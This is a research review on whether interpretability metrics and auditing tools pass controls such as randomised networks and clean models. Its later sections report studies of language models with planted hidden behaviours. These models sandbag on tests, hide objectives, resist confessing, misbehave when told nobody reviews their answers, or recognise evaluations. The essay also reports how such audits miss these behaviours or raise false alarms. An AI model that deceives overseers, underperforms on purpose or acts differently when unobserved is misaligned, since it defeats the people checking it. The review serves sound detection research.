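Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, considered what happens when the alignment map can be any invertible function. They proved that for any algorithm that solves a task, and any network that meets five conditions, some map makes every swap agree with the algorithm. The conditions are:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
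2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, some activations lead to each possible answer.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to give every step of the algorithm a place, in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

None of these conditions requires the network to work anything like the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues also prove that a transformer with random weights almost certainly meets the second, if one ignores rounding.

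In the proof, the map carries out the algorithm. Because the activations identify the whole input, the map can encode that input in every coordinate. A swap then creates a combination that never occurs in an ordinary run, in which one coordinate identifies the source and the rest identify the base. This combination determines the algorithm's answer, which is "no" in the example above, and the inverse map can then return any activations that make the network output "no". The network only needs to be able to produce each answer.

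*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects the theorem to an older philosophical argument that, under a loose enough mapping, almost any physical system implements any computation. The usual response was that the system must also behave correctly under interventions. The theorem strengthens the argument because its mappings meet that requirement, at least for swaps between real inputs.

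The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that training will find one or that the map will work on new inputs. It also doesn't cover most random networks, because they fail the fifth condition. Swapping an input with itself changes nothing, so a network that gets the input wrong will still get it wrong. Such swaps are rare in a random sample of pairs, so random networks could still score high, but only experiments can show whether trained maps reach those scores.

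### Scores on random networks

Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of map. The identity map swaps individual neurons, the linear map applies a rotation or reflection first, and the non-linear map is an invertible neural network. For the equality task, they trained the maps on 1.28 million swaps and scored them on 10,000 new ones. With the most complex map, IIA exceeded 80 per cent on networks with random weights.

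They also tested Pythia models on identifying who receives something. After "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The hypothesised algorithm stores whether the giver is the first or the second person named, then outputs the other name. With non-linear maps, IIA reached 100 per cent on randomly initialised models of all four sizes, from 31 million to 410 million weights. Only the two largest models learn the task when trained. The maps could still align the algorithm with the trained versions of the two smaller models, although less accurately than with their random versions.

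The table combines these results with Geiger and colleagues' single-neuron and linear scores for the equality task. Swapping single neurons is a special case of a linear map, so it can't score higher than the linear map on a random network.

| Task | Map | Trained network | Random network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | Identity (single neurons) | 0.73 at best | About 0.5 |
| Equality | Linear | 1.00 in layer 1, 0.50 in layer 3 | About 0.5 in small networks |
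| Equality | Non-linear | Nearly 1 in every layer | Over 0.80 |
| Names, largest Pythia | Linear | Nearly 1 | Well below 1 |
| Names, largest Pythia | Non-linear | Nearly 1 | Nearly 1 |

Linear maps separate the groups best, but on the equality task they do so only in the early layers. By the third layer, their score on the trained network is also at chance. The network may have already combined the two results into an answer by then, which would make the non-linear map's high score a false positive. Or it may still hold both results in a form that no linear map can isolate. IIA can't distinguish between these possibilities.

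In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues planted one of two algorithms in each network. The task had three pairs, and the answer was yes if the middle pair matched and at least one of the others did. One algorithm checks "left and middle" and "middle and right" separately and accepts either. The other checks "left or right" first and combines the result with the middle pair. They used interchange intervention training to make the second layer store the planted algorithm's intermediate results. With linear maps, the planted algorithm got a perfect score in that layer, and the other got about 0.75 or 0.65, depending on which one they had planted. With non-linear maps, the difference almost vanished. Even the linear scores could mislead. A swap with no effect would score 0.5 here, so someone who tested only the wrong algorithm could mistake 0.75 for partial support.

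On the equality task, an algorithm that just stores the first object and does all its comparisons at the end stayed near an IIA of 0.5 with every map, including the non-linear ones. The maps seem to have been too small. A map trained on only 1,000 swaps scored over 0.99 on those swaps, but with 1.28 million it could not exceed 0.55 even on its training data. A low IIA can also result from stopping training too early. On the smallest random Pythia model, the map's training stalled for about 2,000 steps before its error suddenly dropped.

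### Could the complexity of the map be the measure?

Sutter and colleagues followed the largest Pythia model through training. It began to learn the names task around step 3,000, but an eight-layer non-linear map had nearly perfect IIA at every checkpoint, including the one before training. Maps with one or two layers reached that level only as training went on, and a linear map came close only in the fully trained model. On the equality task, simpler maps also improved during training. Trained and random networks can therefore differ in how complex a map must be to reach a high IIA, even when a large enough map gives both the same score.

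This suggests measuring the size of the smallest map that reaches a fixed IIA, such as 95 per cent. This metric would resemble the message length that Voita and Titov proposed for probes, and would probably separate the trained model from its random version. But map size has no single natural measure. IIA also rose with the width of the map's layers and with the number of coordinates swapped, so the ranking of models could depend on which of these a researcher varied.

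The ranking could also mislead partway through training. A map with four layers did worse on the model at step 1,000 than on the random model. Sutter and colleagues suspect that the model was mostly ignoring context at that point, which would make the names harder to recover. The smallest sufficient map may therefore reflect how easily information can be extracted more than how much of the algorithm the network has learned. In the three-pair task, linear scores for one algorithm rose and then fell during training in the last two layers, while non-linear scores stayed nearly perfect. The network may have kept the same intermediate results but changed how it stored them, in which case recovering them required a more complex map even though the mechanism was still there.

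A safer way to use complexity would be to plot IIA against map size for the trained network and for several randomised copies, and to attribute only the gap between the curves to training. This avoids having to choose one map size. A gap still wouldn't show that the network uses the proposed algorithm, since training could also make a rival algorithm easier to match. With a linear map, IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy on the task, which suggests that even a simple map may be supplying part of the answer.

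### Many perfect explanations of one small network

Even a metric that gives random networks low scores may fail to distinguish between explanations of a trained one. In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data determine its parameters uniquely. Méloux, Portet and colleagues extend this idea to explanations in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). An explanation is non-identifiable if an incompatible explanation meets the same standard. The incompatible explanation either attributes a different algorithm to the network or places the same algorithm in a different part of it.

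They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, and 85 circuits reproduced its behaviour perfectly. They then looked for ways to label each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fit its activations, and found an average of about 536 labellings per circuit, or 45,543 explanations in total. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that could hold the intermediate results. They found 159 placements with an IIA of 1, including some for each algorithm.

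Another of their XOR networks shows how this happens. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Only one first-layer neuron could hold the "not both" result, but either of the other two could hold "at least one". Both placements had perfect IIA.

Some of the explanations differ only in notation. The formula "not (both or neither)" also fitted this network, using the same neurons with the meanings of 0 and 1 swapped. The raw counts therefore overstate the number of substantially different explanations. But whether an explanation uses one neuron or another is a real difference, for example to someone who wants to know which one to monitor.

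As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the trained networks had exactly one perfect placement. Training a network on more logic gates at once reduced these numbers, up to about four gates, so it may be somewhat easier to find a single interpretation for networks that have to do more with the same neurons.

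Méloux and colleagues also found multiple explanations for randomly initialised networks that happened to compute a logic gate, though they don't report how many. Because these networks do compute the gate, an explanation of how they do it could be correct, so they can't serve as negative controls. The result shows only that training isn't what creates the multiple explanations.

Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities but make identical predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network can likewise accept any explanation that works, but a perfect IIA is not enough to show that they have found *the* algorithm.

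### Restricting the maps

The simplest remedy is to allow only linear maps, which assumes that the network stores the algorithm's variables linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some networks don't, including recurrent networks that store sequences non-linearly. In such a network, an algorithm that the network uses may get a low score under a linear map.

Linear maps can also produce false positives, as they did on the random networks with very large hidden layers. *Parasite Features* (2026) found that some linear maps combine causally unrelated features to imitate the hypothesized variable. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject ended up controlling whether the verb was singular or plural. Restricting the map would not have helped with the XOR networks, because their explanations assigned variables directly to neurons without a learned map.

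### Testing on new inputs

A map that captures a real mechanism should still work on new inputs, while one that has memorised its training inputs should fail. In the main Pythia experiment, the test sentences were new but reused names from training. When Sutter and colleagues trained and tested on sentences with no names in common, even complex maps could not align the algorithm with the random model. On the trained model, non-linear maps still had perfect IIA and linear maps scored fairly high. This was the clearest separation between trained and random models that non-linear maps achieved in any of the experiments.

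Testing on new inputs can expose a map that cheats by memorising, but maps can cheat in other ways. On the equality task, the objects were random vectors, so the test inputs were always new, and non-linear maps still scored over 80 per cent on random networks. These maps had probably learned to do the comparison themselves, which works just as well on new objects. New names exposed the cheating on the Pythia task because the map had apparently relied on particular names.

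### Richer interventions

The theorem covers only swaps that use activations some input could produce. Researchers could also set activations to values that no input produces, or swap parts of the network that the algorithm treats as irrelevant, as Gupta and colleagues did when they planted circuits. Méloux and colleagues favour requiring an explanation to account for the whole network and give a causal justification for anything it leaves out. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that even exact agreement under interventions doesn't show where the network represents each variable. Showing this requires a further condition that assigns each variable a separate part of the network.

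These stricter tests assume that a network's behaviour in unnatural states is evidence of how it normally works. Deletion scores for saliency maps depend on the same doubtful assumption, and its failure may explain why some of Gupta and colleagues' planted circuits had low faithfulness. A demanding enough set of interventions could reject a correct explanation along with the false ones.

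## Ordinary models with planted shortcuts and hidden behaviours

Planted circuits give researchers a known mechanism, but only in small networks. To test tools on larger models, researchers usually train an ordinary model to behave in a known way, such as relying on an irrelevant cue or flattering its users, without knowing the mechanism behind the behaviour. They then check whether an interpretability tool reveals the behaviour. For comparison, they use a similar model that lacks the behaviour, where the tool should not detect it.

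Many of these benchmarks report only how often a tool succeeds on the planted models, which says nothing about false alarms. Suppose a tool flags 80 per cent of planted models and 40 per cent of clean ones, and someone uses it on 1,000 models, of which 5 per cent have the behaviour. It correctly flags 40 of the 50 models with the behaviour, but also flags 380 of the 950 without it. The share of alarms that are right is

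$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.05}{0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.4 \times 0.95} \approx 0.095,$$

or about 10 per cent. For half the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 4 per cent. To show that it was this low with 95 per cent confidence, the tool would have to stay silent on about 70 clean models in a row. None of the language-model studies below tested more than a handful.

### Shortcuts and trojans in image classifiers

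Early work used images. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted objects into photographs of scenes and trained networks for which they knew how much the objects mattered. Only a network trained to name the object needs to use it, so a sound saliency method should give the object more weight in that network than in one trained to name the scene. Some methods were more likely than others to produce false positives, highlighting things that mattered little to the network.

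In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo and colleagues (2020) planted a misleading cue in the background of the training images. The explanation methods they tested could reveal the cue but could not conclusively identify mislabelled training examples. In an accompanying study, people failed to identify defective models using the saliency maps and relied mainly on the models' predictions.

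The task is harder when the user does not know what cue to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested saliency maps and two other kinds of explanation in this situation. None worked well, especially when the cue was hard to see, such as a blurred background. In tests on networks that did not rely on the cue, saliency methods sometimes indicated that they did.

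*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic. It compares explanations of networks that rely on a cue with explanations of networks that don't, and argues that some methods may be effective. But an auditor usually has only one network, and can look at its explanations and notice nothing wrong even if they differ measurably from another network's.

A trojan is a hidden trigger, such as a small patch in an image, that makes a network give an answer chosen by whoever planted it. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans of three types. They tested whether people could find the trojans using seven existing tools that generate images from scratch to provoke a particular response from the network, and added two new tools. The generated images were more useful than saliency maps but left much room for improvement.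 Counting only rediscovered trojans doesn't measure how often the same tools would suggest a trigger in a clean network.

### Language models with something to hide

Researchers call a language model with a deliberately trained peculiarity a model organism, by analogy with the animals that biologists study in laboratories. In a 2025 auditing game, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave four teams a model with a hidden objective, which was to please the automated grader that scores a model's answers during training. Three of the teams identified it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The game included no benign models, so a team that always suspected a hidden objective would never have been wrong.

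Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, a subtle preference for Russian interests, or inventing citations about AI safety. They planted each behaviour in two ways, using either example conversations or invented documents that describe it. They combined each of these with two ways of training the model not to confess, which gave four versions per behaviour.

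A language-model agent then questioned each model, usually with one extra tool, and finally made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. The table shows some of the 13 set-ups, each of which the researchers ran 16 times per model.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Many prompts for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
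| Many conversations in which the model writes the user's part | 53.2% |
| Many replies whose opening words are already written | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Replies with an "honesty" direction added to the activations | 22.3% |

In the top three set-ups, a second language model wrote the prompts. When the agent had to write its own, these methods did no better than ordinary chat.

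Tools that read or change activations helped mainly on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On these models, the five tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by about 4 points. They could still make a big difference in individual cases. The agent discovered one model's scepticism of specific laws regulating AI in only one of 16 runs with ordinary chat, but in eight of 16 when it could also see SAE latents.

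These success rates are all for models with planted behaviours. The agent is told to identify a planted behaviour and must always make ten guesses, so it would make ten about a clean model too. A fair control would run it on the unmodified Llama and count how often one of its guesses matched each of the 14 behaviours. Some matches seem likely, since "flatters the user" is a natural guess about almost any chatbot. If so, the success rate for flattery would mean little without subtracting the clean model's rate.

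There is already some evidence of false alarms. Models with the honesty direction added often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent then wasted time investigating them. The same problem could affect *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), which compares ways of getting secrets out of models trained to keep them. One of its simplest prompts asks the model what its secret is, and a model with no secret might well make one up.

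In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) planted precise rules in 720 small models. They trained each model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed facts. Each rule used one to four of the facts. The benchmark has no clean models. Instead, the unused facts serve as negative controls within each model, and a good tool should give them low scores.

An agent saw ten decisions and had to predict the rest. When the models had learned to explain their rule truthfully, asking for the explanation worked at least as well as any interpretability tool. When they gave no explanation or a false one, gradient-based scores improved the agent's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. SAEs, circuit tracing and the logit lens, which translates intermediate activations into words, did not reliably help. Zhong and colleagues found that gradient scores tracked which facts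 affected the decision, whereas the other tools' scores mostly reflected which fact it was and what value it had. A tool that always highlights a car's price will look informative on a model whose rule depends on price, so this flaw can be detected only by testing the tool on models that ignore price.

### Audits that included clean models

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by the UK AI Security Institute that tested for false alarms. One team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, meaning that they deliberately underperformed on some tests of ability. The other three were benign, though two of them had harmless oddities, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. A second team had to decide which models were sandbagging. Its answer counted as correct if it gave a sandbagger at least a 90 per cent probability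 of sandbagging, or a benign model at most 50 per cent.

| Model | Truth | Team's estimate, no further training allowed | Team's estimate, further training allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

Before the team could train the models, it raised four alarms, and only one was right. That one was partly luck, because the team was most confident that Oak underperformed on a reasoning test, where it did not, and less confident that it underperformed on a hacking test, where it did. Counting only the planted models would give a success rate of one in two and leave out the three false alarms.

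Deception probes worked better than reading the models' answers. They correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models, but they also responded to double negatives, and the team did not trust them enough to rely on them.

Further training was the most useful method. Training on a single worked example of a test question restored a sandbagger's full performance, but it sometimes improved benign models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back. The game involved only five models and one team of auditors, which is too few to give reliable error rates. The benign models were also harder than usual to clear, because the first team had designed them to look suspicious.

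Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained five models to misbehave only when the instructions said that nobody would review the answers. One stopped warning users about obvious dangers. For each model, they also trained a control that behaved well whatever the instructions said.

Ten standard ways of extracting a confession failed to distinguish the planted models from their clean counterparts. Half of these methods started the model's reply with an admission, such as "Honestly, the real reason I", and let the model finish the sentence. Clean models completed such sentences with confessions about as often as planted ones. If the researchers had tested only the planted models, every confession would have looked like a success.

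Their own method trains the model on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, but lets only a small random share of the weights change. A model that already has the behaviour should need less change to learn to show it everywhere. When 5 per cent of the weights could change, the planted model showed the behaviour more than its control in all five pairs. If the method were uninformative, this would happen by chance about one time in 32. The auditor must suspect the behaviour beforehand but does not need to know what triggers it.

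Kane and colleagues also tried the method on smaller AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B, after checking whether the planted models differed from the clean one. Each had to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen did. Only seven of 13 passed. The main AuditBench results come from the Llama versions, which may be better, but the check shows that a benchmark can easily penalise a tool for missing a behaviour the model barely shows.

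The method separated all seven models from the original Qwen. This is weaker evidence than the five pairs, because the original had no extra training. The method might have detected fine-tuning in general, as a random dictionary did in the study by Chen and colleagues. A better comparison model would have had the same training without the peculiarity.

They then tested a behaviour that nobody had planted. Other researchers had found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it has not, but had failed to find prompts that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues trained it on each behaviour and divided the behaviour's strength after partial training by its strength after full training. With 5 per cent of the trainable weights, the ratio was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two. This is the expected pattern, but developers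 also train models specifically not to abuse users or recommend drugs, which might make those behaviours slow to learn.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Even a benchmark with good controls can mislead if the planted behaviour is unusually easy to find. Researchers typically plant a behaviour by fine-tuning a finished model on thousands of examples about a single subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that this leaves traces in the model's activations even when it processes text unrelated to that subject.

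They gave 10,000 passages of ordinary web text to a model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five positions:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{i} \left(h^{\text{after}}_{ij} - h^{\text{before}}_{ij}\right),$$

where $h_{ij}$ is the activation vector at position $j$ of passage $i$. They then translated the average into words. For a model that had learned false facts about baking cakes, the words included "culinary", although the passages were not about baking. Adding the average to the model's activations made it write recipes in reply to unrelated requests.

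Across 33 planted models, an agent with this information worked out the broad purpose of the fine-tuning in 91 per cent of cases. The best agent without it, which could send the models 50 prompts, succeeded in 39 per cent. The agent with the information still succeeded for 82 per cent of the models when it could not prompt them.

Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can improve its predictions by always giving cake-related text a higher probability. To test this, they replaced the part of the activations that lies along $\bar{\delta}_j$ with its value from before fine-tuning. The models' predictions got worse on the fine-tuning data, as expected, and improved on ordinary text in two of three models. Broad training of the kind that turns a raw language model into a chatbot left little or no trace.

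A tool could therefore do well on these benchmarks by detecting the subject of recent training. It might find nothing in a model that picked up the same behaviour gradually, from examples scattered through varied data. This makes results like those in *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) hard to interpret. Its method fits a single dictionary to a model before and after fine-tuning and reserves some latents for the differences. It found a latent related to the planted behaviour in all ten models tested, while an earlier method did so in six. The new method is clearly better on narrowly trained models, but reserving latents for the differences may help most when those differences are large and simple, as they are after narrow fine-tuning.

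Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated text into the training data was a partial remedy. Even one unrelated document for every ten about the planted facts weakened the traces considerably. In one small Llama model, however, the mixing also weakened the planted beliefs, so a tool may do worse on such a model only because the planted beliefs are weaker.

### Planting a behaviour more realistically

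Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, dealt with that problem by adjusting the training until models with the same peculiarity showed it about equally often. They made 61 small models with seven training methods. Some stated false facts about baking, some favoured Italian food, and some mentioned submarines whenever the military came up. In the most realistic method, they repeated a stage of the model's original training with altered data, instead of adding narrow training at the end. They also made 96 "students" by training a clean model of a different type on the answers of a model that had the peculiarity.

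One tool they tried was the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions in plain English about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, report that oracles match or beat the best earlier methods on auditing benchmarks. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, warn that current oracles can give vague or made-up answers, which makes false alarms a particular concern.

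| How the model acquired the peculiarity | How often the oracle's answers revealed it |
|---|---|
| All seven training methods, average | 41.1% |
| Altered data in the original training | 10.8% |
| Learned from another model's answers, average | 16.3% |
| Same, when the other model had learned from example conversations | 28.9% |
| Same, when the other model had learned from documents | 21.7% |
| Same, when the other model had learned from pairs of better and worse answers | 5.6% |

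The same tool could thus look fairly good or almost useless depending on how the researchers planted the behaviour. The ranking of the training methods also changed from one peculiarity to another. Szablewski and colleagues checked for false alarms by applying the scoring for each peculiarity to models that had a different one. Oracles rarely scored by accident, but many of the logit lens results were no higher than these accidental scores. AuditBench could use the same check without training new models, by counting how often the guesses about one model match another model's behaviour.

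Mixing in unrelated data hid the peculiarity less effectively than it had for Minder and colleagues. It made the peculiarity harder for the oracle to find in two of eight comparisons and easier in two, and it made little difference in the other four. Using the students took the fewest resources of any way to make a hard test, but the test may not be realistic, because nobody yet knows how easy a comparable behaviour would be to detect if a model had acquired it by accident.

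Narrow training can also make tools look worse than they are. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 80 of the Pando models and found that their training had damaged them. Their step-by-step reasoning was easy to tell apart from the original model's, and their chat quality had fallen to 86 per cent of the original model's. Retraining them on pairs of better and worse answers repaired much of the damage. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. Across 19 models from the study by Szablewski and colleagues, logit-lens results correlated at 0.76 with scores on a test of general knowledge. The logit lens's poor result on Pando may therefore be partly due to damage to the models.

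Wang and colleagues advise against mixing in chat data, because it made the models' reasoning less natural in all six of their comparisons. They prefer to plant the behaviour first and then move the weights part of the way back:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{planted}} .$$

In a model trained to recommend more aggressive treatment for younger patients, setting $q$ to 0.8 left the bias as strong as before and brought the model closer to the original in other respects. At 0.6 or below, the bias became too weak to use.

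More natural models were easier to audit in some cases and harder in others. Among models with a racial bias in prescribing, a tool similar to the logit lens detected more of the bias in those that kept more of their medical knowledge (a correlation of 0.49). Among models with a gender bias in diagnosis, it detected less of the bias in those that kept more of their chat quality (a correlation of −0.40). Researchers therefore can't correct a tool's score for unrealistic training by a fixed amount, and have to test the tool on models whose behaviours were planted in several different ways.

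## Which tests a metric should have to pass

Researchers who find known-groups tests informative can still disagree about whether a metric should have to pass them. One position is that every quantitative claim should routinely include a comparison with a randomised system. A narrower position is that this comparison is needed only when a score is used as evidence of what a network learned. A third is that tools should be judged by how much they help with real tasks.

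### Making the comparison routine

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes the first position. It asks researchers to compare each finding with the result of the same analysis on a system that lacks the mechanism, report the uncertainty, and state the scope of the claim. The paper also sets out a formal framework, but researchers don't have to use its notation as long as they could say what they measured and which alternatives they compared it against.

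Part of the argument for the comparison is that it takes little compute, since many of the contrasts need no retraining and the Monte Carlo test can reach significance with 20 randomised copies. But the researcher also has to repeat the analysis on every copy. This is quick for a linear probe, whereas an SAE requires training a new dictionary each time. Training one took Korznikov and colleagues about 12 hours on one A100 data-centre graphics processor (GPU), so 20 copies would take about 240 hours for a single layer.

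Korznikov and colleagues propose a smaller minimum for researchers who introduce a new type of SAE and use standard metrics to argue that it learns meaningful features. These researchers would train Korznikov and colleagues' three frozen baselines on the same data and with the same settings as the new SAE, then score all four on the metrics used in the argument. This takes about 48 GPU-hours, or 144 with three seeds.

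They advise interpreting the gap on each metric separately instead of giving one overall verdict. This is sensible because a small gap means little when the metric ignores the random component. For example, an auto-interpretability score ignores a frozen decoder.

It is more reasonable to require researchers to run the comparison than to require the scores to differ. Rotating the activations should not change a linear probe's accuracy, and a metric of how well descriptions fit latents may correctly give trained and randomised networks similar scores. Requiring a difference would reject both metrics. It would be better to require researchers to predict the result, run the comparison and publish the scores even if they don't differ.

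### Asking for it only when the claim is about training

The narrower position rests on the objection that random networks contain real structure, which a description can capture correctly. Someone who claims only that their descriptions are accurate therefore doesn't need the metric to score a randomised network lower. They still need evidence that the metric penalises wrong descriptions, which a randomised network can't provide.

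This rule fits the logic of testing better than the broad one, but it relies on authors to state their claims exactly. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) suggests that they often claim too much. Raters placed each claim and the method behind it on a scale that ranks causal evidence above correlation. The four language models among the raters judged between 34.4 and 50.5 per cent of the claims to be stronger than the method could support. Agreement among the raters was only moderate, so the true share is uncertain. One pattern to look for is a causal claim that rests on probing alone.

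Careful wording may not be enough, because readers are likely to take a high interpretability score as a good sign about the network. A reasonable compromise is to make the comparison the default and let authors omit it if they state beside the score that the score is not evidence about training.

### Judging tools by whether they help

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and turned to problems it considers important for making advanced AI go well (Nanda, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). The team now measures progress with proxy tasks, which are objective tasks on current models that stand in for the real goal.

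SAEs were one reason for the change. The team spent much of 2024 on them, measuring progress by how well they reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. According to Nanda, the team learned little from this about whether SAEs were useful, because nobody knew how much a smaller reconstruction error mattered. The team learned more from proxy tasks. It had expected classifiers built on a few latents to perform better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. It then reduced its work on SAEs, although it still considers them good for discovering things nobody was looking for.

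This is a strong argument against relying on reconstruction scores, but task success is also a score and can mislead in the same way. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that a usefulness benchmark with no comparison system can still report findings where there are none. In Chen and colleagues' study of fine-tuning, for example, a dictionary of random directions detected the change as clearly as a trained dictionary did. Without the random dictionary, the result would have looked like a practical success for SAEs.

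One of Nanda's examples shows what such controls might look like. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment on the company's existing tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the activations, the model misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. Nanda thinks the method worked, but notes that the direction might have contained something that caused the misbehaviour. Subtracting unrelated directions of the same size would show how much misbehaviour comes merely from disturbing the activations.

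In the other example, an auditing game, teams looked for a model's hidden objective. Their dataset included some obviously suspicious training documents, so some solutions amounted to an elaborate text search. A fair control would give another team the same documents and no interpretability tools.

Nanda agrees that baselines are crucial when the contribution is a new method. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, add that somebody still has to define what "works" means, because success on one benchmark may not carry over to real use. The remaining disagreement is mostly about which systems are worth testing on. Nanda holds research on toy models, GPT-2 small and models with planted behaviours to a higher standard, because their quirks may not generalise. Most tests with known answers use such systems. Although this is a good reason not to treat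 a pass as sufficient, it is a weaker reason to ignore a failure, unless someone can name what the toy system lacks, such as the larger gradients missing from Gupta and colleagues' planted networks.

### Minimum tests for four claims

A requirement is easier to apply if it starts from the claim. The table suggests a minimum for four common ones.

| Claim | Contrast | Expected direction | What a failure would mean |
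|---|---|---|---|
| "These latents are describable" | Correct descriptions against ones that are too broad, too narrow or taken from another latent | Correct descriptions score higher | The metric can't judge descriptions, so a high score is not evidence for them |
| "Training produced these features" | The trained network against randomised copies that keep the trained embeddings, with a new dictionary for each | The trained network scores higher | The features may come from the text or the embeddings, or the metric may miss what training added |
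| "This circuit does the task" | A planted circuit against damaged and padded versions, then the proposed circuit against random ones of the same size | The planted circuit ranks first, and the proposed one beats the random ones | In the first comparison, the metric is unsound; in the second, the circuit is no better than a random choice |
| "This tool finds hidden behaviours" | Models with the behaviour, planted in several ways, against models with similar training but no such behaviour | Frequent alarms on the first group and few on the second | The tool may be detecting fine-tuning or making likely guesses |

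Only the test in the second row needs a randomised network. Every metric that scores explanations should have to pass some version of the test in the first row, because a metric that can't rank a correct explanation above a wrong one can't support any of these claims. This test also usually takes the least work, since it doesn't change the network.

### A worked validation report

Suppose a researcher invents a *context score* for SAE latents. A language model reads a latent's description and two passages that end in the same word, only one of which activates the latent. It picks the passage that fits the description, so guessing gives 0.5. If a latent is active every time its word occurs, no such pair exists and the latent gets 0.5 automatically. A dictionary's score is the average over 200 random latents.

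The construct is how much of the network's learned use of context the descriptions capture. The researcher writes this down before scoring anything, along with five predictions and a margin of 0.05. The margin is the smallest difference that would lead anyone to choose one dictionary over another.

The first three predictions are that the score will fall by more than the margin when the researcher replaces a latent's description with each of three worse ones. For a latent that responds to "the" in mathematical writing, these are another latent's description, one that is too broad ("the word 'the'") and one that is too narrow ("'the' in geometry"). The fourth prediction is that trained networks will outscore randomised copies that keep the trained embeddings, also by more than the margin. The fifth is that the score will rise over four checkpoints from the same training run. A metric unrelated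 to training progress would put the four checkpoints in the right order one time in 24.

For replication, the researcher uses ten small language models trained from different random seeds, each paired with one randomised copy. The pair is the unit of analysis, however many latents it contains. Every network gets its own SAE, so the differences between pairs include the variation from retraining an SAE. To save time, the researcher tests the checkpoints of only three models.

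| Contrast | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Correct description against another latent's | 0.68 and 0.51 | Pass |
| Correct against too broad | 0.68 and 0.52 | Pass |
| Correct against too narrow | 0.68 and 0.66 | Fail |
| Trained against randomised | 0.68 and 0.56 | Pass |
| Four checkpoints in order | Right order in one model of three | Fail |

The gap between trained and randomised networks averages 0.12, with a standard deviation of 0.05 across the ten pairs. Its 95 per cent confidence interval is

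$$0.12 \pm 2.26 \times \frac{0.05}{\sqrt{10}} \approx 0.084 \text{ to } 0.156,$$

which lies entirely above the margin. The randomised copies score a little above 0.5, as one might expect, because random layers also mix in information from neighbouring words.

Narrow descriptions lower the score by only 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The 90 per cent interval for the fall runs from 0.008 to 0.032, entirely below the margin, so the metric clearly fails this test. The score barely falls because a passage of algebra still fits "geometry" better than a recipe does, so the language model picks the right one. In the two models with the wrong checkpoint order, only the last two checkpoints changed places, which suggests that the metric can detect large differences in training but not small ones.

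Given these results, the context score can help show that a dictionary describes some learned use of context in small models of this kind. It should not be used to choose between a precise description and a narrower one, or to compare networks late in training. It also ignores the decoder, so shuffling a dictionary's directions would not change its score.

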